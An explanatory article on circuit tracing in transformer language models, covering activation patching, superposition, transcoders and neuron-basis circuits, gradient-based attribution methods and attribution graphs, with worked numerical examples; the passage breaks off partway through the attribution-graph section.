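# Circuit tracing in language models: finding modules and measuring the resources they use

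## Background: the parts of a transformer and the idea of a circuit

Circuit tracing is a set of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output and how those parts affect one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. The networks discussed here are transformer language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large one has billions of numerical parameters, which are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. Training doesn't show which parts handle grammar and which handle geography, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

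### What the model computes for one token

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, predicts the next token. For example, given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a good model gives "Rome" a high score at the last position, where the current token is "in". For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token.

The first step is a lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an embedding, and the model places that vector at the token's position. A stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), and both work in the same style: they read the current vector, compute something from it, and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running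 vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just a sum:

residual stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the vector before each reading, a complication that Elhage and colleagues mostly set aside.)

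Since every part of the model adds its output to the same sum, any part can directly affect any later part, even across many layers. A contribution stays in the stream until something cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads cancel information by reading it and writing its negative, which would free up room. Room seems to be scarce, because the stream has between a few hundred and tens of thousands of dimensions, while an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, a hundred neurons per dimension have already written to the stream halfway through a 50-layer model.

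An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes the result through a nonlinear function, which roughly lets large positive values through and suppresses negative ones. It then adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they work on one position at a time. In the example, the vector at the last position started out as the embedding of "in", which contains nothing about the Colosseum, so another part of the model has to bring that information over.

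### Where a head reads and what it copies

Attention heads do the carrying. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. A head reads from the stream at some positions and writes to the stream at another, usually through a narrow slice of 64 or 128 dimensions. Its work splits into two calculations. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at the receiving position and xⱼ for the stream at a position it might read from:

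score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · xⱼ

The softmax turns the scores into attention weights A(i, j), which add up to one across the positions j. The QK matrix ("query" and "key") therefore determines which positions the head attends to, while the OV matrix ("output" and "value") determines what it copies from them and in what form.

Elhage and colleagues found a small defect in one-layer models that shows how separate a head's attention is from what it adds to the prediction. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The current word, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head attends back to "keep". What the head then adds to the prediction depends on "keep" alone. So the same head must also make the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

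The split is convenient for tracing. Once a researcher records the attention weights and holds them fixed, everything the heads do becomes linear, and the researcher can calculate exactly how much each source contributed. But the trace then leaves out why the heads attended where they did. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". A trace with fixed attention correctly shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output, but it omits the main thing to explain, which is why the heads attended to that token rather than any other.

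### Superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to trace a circuit by working out what each neuron detects and following the connections. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations between concepts, and the weight alone cannot separate them.

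Olah and colleagues also proposed a cause they named superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions by letting them overlap. For example, one layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron and instead spreads the car information over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

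Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition on purpose in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions (say 20 features into 5) and then recover the list. When most features were active at once, the network kept the five most important ones, gave each its own direction, and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones in directions that were not quite perpendicular to each other. With this overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. But this interference occurs only when a feature is active, and a nonlinear function at the output can remove the faint activity. Networks without that function did not show superposition at any level of rarity.

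So superposition can happen under fairly natural conditions. How much of it real language models contain is a separate question, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to them. Still, the idea led much of the field to stop treating neurons as the basic parts. Researchers turned instead to learned features, which are directions that a second, sparse model (such as a transcoder) extracts from the network's activity. They hoped that each feature would stand for a single concept.

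That choice is under dispute again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, a reversal for a co-author of *Zoom In*. Cammarata now attributes the difficulty of interpreting the late layers to architectural problems and weak tools, and reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, make 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the wider thesis a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

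### What a circuit is

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. A unit is the smallest part the analysis considers, such as an attention head, a whole MLP block, a single neuron or a learned feature. The wording of the definition varies between papers, as *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) points out. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that join them, and they could sometimes work out its algorithm directly from the weights. More recent definitions include a causal claim. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, defines a circuit as the subgraph "causally responsible for a specific behavior". Under that definition, testing whether something is a circuit requires intervening on the model, because inspecting the weights is not enough.

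The standard small example of a transformer circuit is the induction circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in models with two attention layers and no MLPs. It continues repeated text, as in the Aunt Sally prompt. In the first layer, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also holds "the previous token was Aunt". In the second layer, another head at the final "Aunt" gives a high score to any position holding that information, reads from it, and raises the probability of "Sally". Neither head could do this alone. The first head changes where the second one reads by affecting its QK side.

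Research on circuits began in 2020 with the vision model InceptionV1. The 2021 framework applied the idea to transformers, though mainly to toy ones without MLP layers. Over the next few years, researchers mapped circuits of heads for single tasks in real language models, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), they first did this by hand, then with automated search, then with faster approximations based on gradients. In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), from a team at the AI company Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs, which map the influences among learned features on a single prompt. This work aimed to reverse-engineer whole models, a goal the large labs have since stepped back from. Google DeepMind's team described such a shift in *A Pragmatic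 Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

### Testing a part by changing it

The bluntest intervention is ablation, which switches a unit off. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many texts, which is slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. If the model no longer answers "Rome" after an ablation, the unit mattered somehow. But it might have mattered because it registers that the text is English, or that a place name is due. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend a more controlled experiment, which goes like this:

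1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on one prompt and save its internal activations.
3. Run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value.
4. Measure how far the output moves between "Rome" and "Paris", usually as the difference between their two logits.

This procedure is called activation patching. Both prompts are in English and both call for a city, so the parts of the model that handle language and answer type receive much the same input in both runs, and the comparison does not identify them. If an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt replaced the Louvre prompt, the same procedure would locate the parts that track language.

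The direction of the copying changes what the experiment tests. Copying Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests necessity: it shows which units the model needs to keep outputting "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Copying Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, or denoising, tests sufficiency by showing which units are enough to restore "Rome". The two tests can give quite different results. If the output depends on A and B together, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B still has its value from the Louvre run. If either A or B is enough by itself, denoising finds both, but noising one at a time misses them because the other still produces the behaviour.

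*PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, states that when a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The case of A and B shows that this does not necessarily follow, and similar cases occur in real models. When researchers ablate certain heads in the task with two people, backup heads that were previously inactive partly replace them. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head looked less than a third as important as it was.

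*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much patching one site at a time misses in an idealised setting with simple linear connections, where a cubic polynomial describes how the patched sites jointly affect the output. It misses the terms that mix variables from different sites, which are 3 of the 10 possible terms (30%) with two sites and 40 of the 56 (71.4%) with five.

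For a whole circuit, then, researchers change many units at once. To test necessity they ablate the circuit and see how much the behaviour suffers. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare the circuit with a random set of other units, equal in number and in the mix of types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

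To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Many papers call this faithfulness. The result depends on the type of ablation, and *CircuitKIT* notes that switching types can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

Neither test measures a circuit's size. The entire model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually do not claim to have found the smallest set that works. So we can ask two questions about any behaviour: which parts of the model produce it, and how much of the model it uses. Most of the literature addresses the first. Counting parts doesn't fully answer the second, because the count depends on the unit chosen. The models that Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 units if a unit is a head or an MLP block,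 and between 229,376 and 350,208 if it is a neuron, so one MLP block counts as either one unit or several thousand. And if neurons do hold several concepts in superposition, a neuron in the "Rome" circuit may also be used for other things, and counting the whole neuron towards "Rome" would overstate how much of the model "Rome" uses.

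## The units of a circuit: heads, neurons and learned features

Before looking for a circuit, researchers must decide what units it can consist of. The easiest option is to use parts the architecture supplies, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. There are far fewer of these than neurons, they need no extra training, and researchers can switch them off one at a time. But they are large, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to use them because each one plays many unrelated roles across ordinary text. If a circuit for "The Colosseum is in" contains the whole MLP block of layer 12, we learn roughly which part of the model is involved but very little about what it computes.

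A head can also be too small to be the unit of a circuit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention layers of a four-layer model and found jobs, such as attending to the previous token, that several heads share. A circuit made of heads would list several units for that one job, and each head may also do other jobs.

The finer alternatives to heads and blocks are the model's own neurons and learned features, and researchers now disagree about which to use.

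### From autoencoders to transcoders

The best-known source of learned features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the vector x at one point in the model, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations f (nearly all of them zero), and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_pre

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the b terms are constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The training objective favors an accurate x̂ and few active features.

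An SAE is useful for finding what the model represents at one point, but a circuit also includes the connections between points, which are hard to describe with SAEs. Suppose one SAE finds a "Colosseum" feature just before an MLP and another finds a "Rome" feature just after it. The path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. How much "Colosseum" contributes to "Rome" depends on what else is raising or lowering the same neurons' activations at that moment, so the connection has no fixed strength.

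A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input, so its features replace the neurons and their nonlinear functions. If feature s writes the vector d into the residual stream and a later feature t reads along the direction e, the direct connection between them is the dot product of d and e, which is the same on every prompt. Paths through attention heads also depend on where the heads attend. Transcoders therefore suit circuit analysis better than autoencoders, which only redescribe a representation. However, a transcoder can match the MLP's output without computing it the same way.

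### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP. If researchers train one for every layer, similar features appear in layer after layer and fill the resulting graphs with duplicates. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem and presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders. In an extreme case reported by Ameisen and colleagues, per-layer transcoders given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

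A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets a feature read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Write x(ℓ) for the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) for the true output of that layer's MLP. The feature activations at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

JumpReLU returns zero for anything below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged, so a weak match counts as no match. The CLT then estimates each MLP output as a sum over the features of all layers so far:

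ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1, …, ℓ

The estimate for layer 5, for example, has five parts, one from the features at each of layers 1 to 5. Every feature therefore has one encoder vector but a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²

L_sparsity = λ · Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i(ℓ)‖ · aᵢ(ℓ))

The first loss penalises errors in the estimated MLP outputs, and the second penalises active features. In the second, aᵢ(ℓ) is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, and W_dec,i(ℓ) is all of that feature's decoder vectors concatenated. The tanh function is nearly linear for small values and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total is close to a count of active features. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents the CLT from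 lowering the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoders to compensate. The constant c sets how soon the tanh levels off, and λ sets the weight of the feature penalty relative to the error penalty.

The number of features in a circuit depends partly on λ, c and the size of the dictionary, all of which researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 88 features were active per token in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku. A higher λ would have lowered both averages without any change to the underlying models. Feature counts are therefore hard to compare across dictionaries.

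Sharing features across layers makes circuits easier to read. The average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), and the chain of Copenhagen features collapsed into features at layer 1. But some of the steps that disappeared may have been real. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. The per-layer graph would therefore be better for finding out how many layers a behaviour occupies.

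CLTs are also large, because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. Draye and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with 65,536 features per layer. That requires 16 encoder matrices and 136 decoder matrices, or about 20 billion weights for a model that has about one billion. Per-layer transcoders of the same width would need about 4 billion. The training run took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on the somewhat larger Gemma 2 2B takes 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 210 H100-hours. A university group can manage that much computation, but it has to train a new CLT for every new model.

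### Circuits made of neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them as units requires no extra training. Most of the field had set them aside because they assumed a circuit made of neurons would be impractically large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on subject-verb agreement. The main model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should give "have" a higher logit than "has". Each prompt is paired with one whose subject differs in number. Each of the four sentence templates has 300 pairs for finding the circuit and 40 held-out pairs for testing it.

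For each type of unit, Arora and colleagues estimated how much every unit contributed to the difference between the two logits. They took the top k as the circuit and set all other units of that type to their average values. They then computed

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(model) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ means that every unit is ablated. This measures sufficiency. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running, so it is a test of necessity. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

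Earlier comparisons with learned features used MLP outputs, the individual numbers in the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the MLP, before the last matrix mixes them. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Researchers describe neurons as forming a privileged basis, unlike the residual stream. If the whole residual stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were adjusted to match, the model would behave the same way, so there is no reason to expect the 300th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. Rotating the neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

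SAE features still gave slightly smaller circuits at this stage. The gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching, a better way of estimating contributions that the next section explains. About 200 neurons were then enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. Experiments on Gemma 2 2B and 9B supported the same conclusions.

This is good evidence that neurons can form compact circuits, although agreement in four templates is a very simple task. The figure of 200 includes only MLP neurons. It excludes the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, which were left working. The same neuron at two token positions also counts as two units, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

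Arora and colleagues also list drawbacks of learned features. An SAE or transcoder never reproduces the model exactly, and the difference goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Features also split when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A general feature can also be absorbed, which means that a more specific feature takes over some of its cases and the general one does not fire on them, even though they fit its description.

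### Are neurons legible?

A small circuit is of little use if nobody can tell what its units do. The argument for learned features has always been that neurons are too polysemantic to interpret. Its main support comes from the theory of superposition and from a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, who set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero, tried a range of thresholds, and measured how accurate, sparse and interpretable the remaining neurons were. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) beat per-layer transcoders on every measure, and both did much better than the neurons.

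Arora and colleagues consider this an incomplete baseline, and they have a point. The threshold selects neurons by how active they are, whereas they selected neurons by their effect on the output. The threshold also deletes all negative activations. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd, so a rule like this would discard one of those two ranges.

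In the October 2026 essay, Cammarata disputes the other support by denying that any later neuron reads the car information supposedly hidden among InceptionV1's dog neurons. A preliminary audit of Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, taken separately) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

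Some of that change comes from better tools, and some from a looser definition of a single job. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A rater who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata sees a single job that has expanded to include related text, but grants that the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and several.

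Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire avoid some of this argument by testing whether descriptions of neurons make correct predictions. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. A model also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating that neuron. They also report that some neurons really are polysemantic.

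They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In their most quoted result, a test of sparsity, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts on each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this test left the expert that every token uses untouched. When that expert is included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

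The reply also tests 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A circuit can therefore be sparse as a fraction of the model and still contain more than a quarter of a million units to explain on one token. These counts are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because keeping one logit difference intact is a much weaker requirement than keeping all predictions nearly as good as before.

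Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest judging neurons by what they add to the model's output, whereas most descriptions summarise what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, so a circuit made of interpretable neurons isn't necessarily small. In Part 2, on safety applications, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they steered the model about as well as trained methods.

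In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the Goodfire work and expects at least some of it to carry over to the labs' own models, but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to those models because their architectures are not public.

Learned features are directions, and a direction need not have the same meaning at every strength, though researchers usually assume that moving further along it means more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. These vectors were built to behave this way, so they don't show that SAE or transcoder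 features do the same.

Using features as units also greatly increases the number of connections. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread) still treats neurons as polysemantic and rewrites a one-layer model in terms of tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. Giving every pair of units that could interact an explicit weight turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. Many of these weights are side effects of passing everything through a narrow residual stream. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raises the loss by only 0.01, but the helpful weights that remain still seem to outnumber the original model's parameters.

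Neurons now look like at least as good a default as learned features for tracing circuits. They need no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error, and are about as sparse on the tasks tested. It is much less certain that 90% of neurons have a single function. That figure comes from a preliminary audit, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it.

### Training models with sparse weights

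Researchers can train a model whose own parts are simpler instead of looking for better units in an existing model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then pruned each model to the smallest set of nodes that could still do a given task. Each node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight. Averaged over 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted text equally well.

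The simplest example is a circuit that chooses between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron fires on any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are used outside this circuit. In more complex tasks, concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

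These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. The researchers have tried to make the method useful for ordinary dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. When they edited the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the edit to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark.

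Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested the smallest possible unit, the single weight, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and asked a language model to write a short rule that picks out those places. They then tested the rule on text the language model had not seen. A weight passed if restoring it only where the rule applied undid most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid little of it. About 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models passed reliably, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. So most weights remain unexplained even in the sparse model, and single weights are nearly useless as units in ordinary models.

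### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights of an ordinary model without assuming that they line up with single weights, neurons or heads. Bushnaq and colleagues present its latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces (plus a small remainder),

W ≈ Σ_c U_c · V_cᵀ

where each piece, a subcomponent, reads along the one direction V_c and writes along the one direction U_c. A second network estimates which subcomponents matter at each token. Training then demands that the model's output survive the removal of the rest in any combination, wholly or partly, including combinations that an adversary picks to do the most damage. This guards against a kind of false economy. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, and a laxer test would call both unnecessary.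 Other terms in the loss keep the number of important subcomponents low, discourage any one of them from being important too often, and keep the remainder small.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were used, and an average of 205 mattered at each token. The model has 28 heads and MLP blocks in total, and 12,288 MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the low number of MLP subcomponents as one reason to think that superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If the MLPs packed many mechanisms into each neuron, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. This inference assumes that the decomposition found most of the mechanisms. It could have missed a good deal, because with only the important subcomponents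 switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training.

Comparing VPD with transcoders also raises the problem of what to count. A CLT feature writes to several layers, a per-layer feature writes to one, and a subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, of which each MLP has two. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active units per module, active units per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD gave the better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on all three measures. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave both methods the same training objective, VPD no longer did better in every comparison.

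## How a circuit is traced on a single prompt

Once researchers have chosen their units, they have to find the few that matter for a given output. The most direct way is to repeat activation patching for every unit in the model. Write x for the original prompt ("The Colosseum is in"), x′ for the contrasting prompt ("The Louvre is in"), a_u for the activation of unit u, and L for a score of the output, such as the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit. Then

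effect(u) = L(x, with a_u set to its value on x′) − L(x)

This measures the effect directly, but every unit needs its own run of the model. Researchers can also patch a single connection, because the input to a head or MLP block is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, and they can swap one term of that sum. Testing every connection takes even more runs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that circuit researchers have studied heavily. In larger models, researchers usually estimate all the effects at once.

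### Estimating every effect at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as an activation changes:

score(u) = (a_u(x′) − a_u(x)) · ∂L(x)/∂a_u

The first factor is how far the patch would move the activation, and the second is how steeply the output responds at the starting point. Their product is a first-order Taylor approximation of the true effect, which assumes that the output changes linearly between the two prompts. Scoring every unit takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients). Edge attribution patching, or EAP, scores connections the same way, but takes the gradient at the input of the receiving unit.

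The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose L equals a unit's activation up to 1, and stays at 1 for any higher activation. The activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. Patching lowers L from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching gives the unit a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG:

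score(u→v) = (a_u(x′) − a_u(x)) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1, …, m

Here z and z′ are the token embeddings of the two prompts, so the model runs on m blends of them. In the example, suppose the activation changes linearly with the blend. With m = 5, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, which averages 0.2, so the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. As m increases, the score approaches the true value of −1.

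Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough. On six simple tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found circuits that were at least as sufficient as EAP's, though circuits based on full patching sometimes beat both. Averaging also allows a more general L, the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the normal model's. EAP cannot use this measure because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched, so every gradient there is zero too.

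Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass but changes the quantity that the pass computes. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

score(u) = (a_u(x′) − a_u(x)) · ρ_u

To find ρ, RelP treats most nonlinear steps as multiplication by the factor that applied on the original prompt. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that input. An ordinary gradient accounts for how this number changes with the input, whereas RelP holds it fixed. It also fixes the attention weights and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream.

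Many recent models have MLPs that multiply two signals together, and RelP gives each signal half the credit for the product. If the signals are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each signal by its gradient would credit each with 6, for a total of 12. Halving gives each signal 3, so the credits add up to the product.

These changes make a large difference in deep models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the task with two people. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with true patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

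In the subject-verb agreement experiments, Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes. RelP took one and did better in almost every setting.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a contrasting prompt that lines up with the original token by token. For many behaviours, nobody knows the right contrast. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested RelP with zero as the reference value, which makes the score a_u(x) · ρ_u. This works on a single prompt, but without a contrast it also gives credit to units that only register the language or the type of answer.

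### Building the attribution graph

The attribution-graph method also works on a single prompt and freezes many of the same quantities as RelP. Its main output is a map of which units act on which others, whereas the scores above mostly give a ranking. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method with an example about an invented organisation. They gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG".

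Circuit tracing begins by replacing the model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). This replacement model is too inaccurate to use directly, because small errors at each layer build up. Even with the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

Researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the cross-layer transcoder's estimate at every layer and token position, and add those differences to the replacement model as constants. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The local replacement model then exactly matches the original's activations at every layer and its final logits, but only for this prompt,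 because the recorded differences would be wrong for any other.

After the freezing, the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds that decide whether each feature is active. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the researchers can split each feature's input into separate contributions. The graph has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the active features at each token position
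- the error terms
- the most likely output tokens

An edge from source s to target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ) · e_t

Feature s writes the vector d_s(ℓ) at layer ℓ, and t reads the direction e_t. The matrix J(ℓ) adds up every linear route from that layer and position to the place where t reads. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the head's OV matrix. The sum over ℓ runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t.

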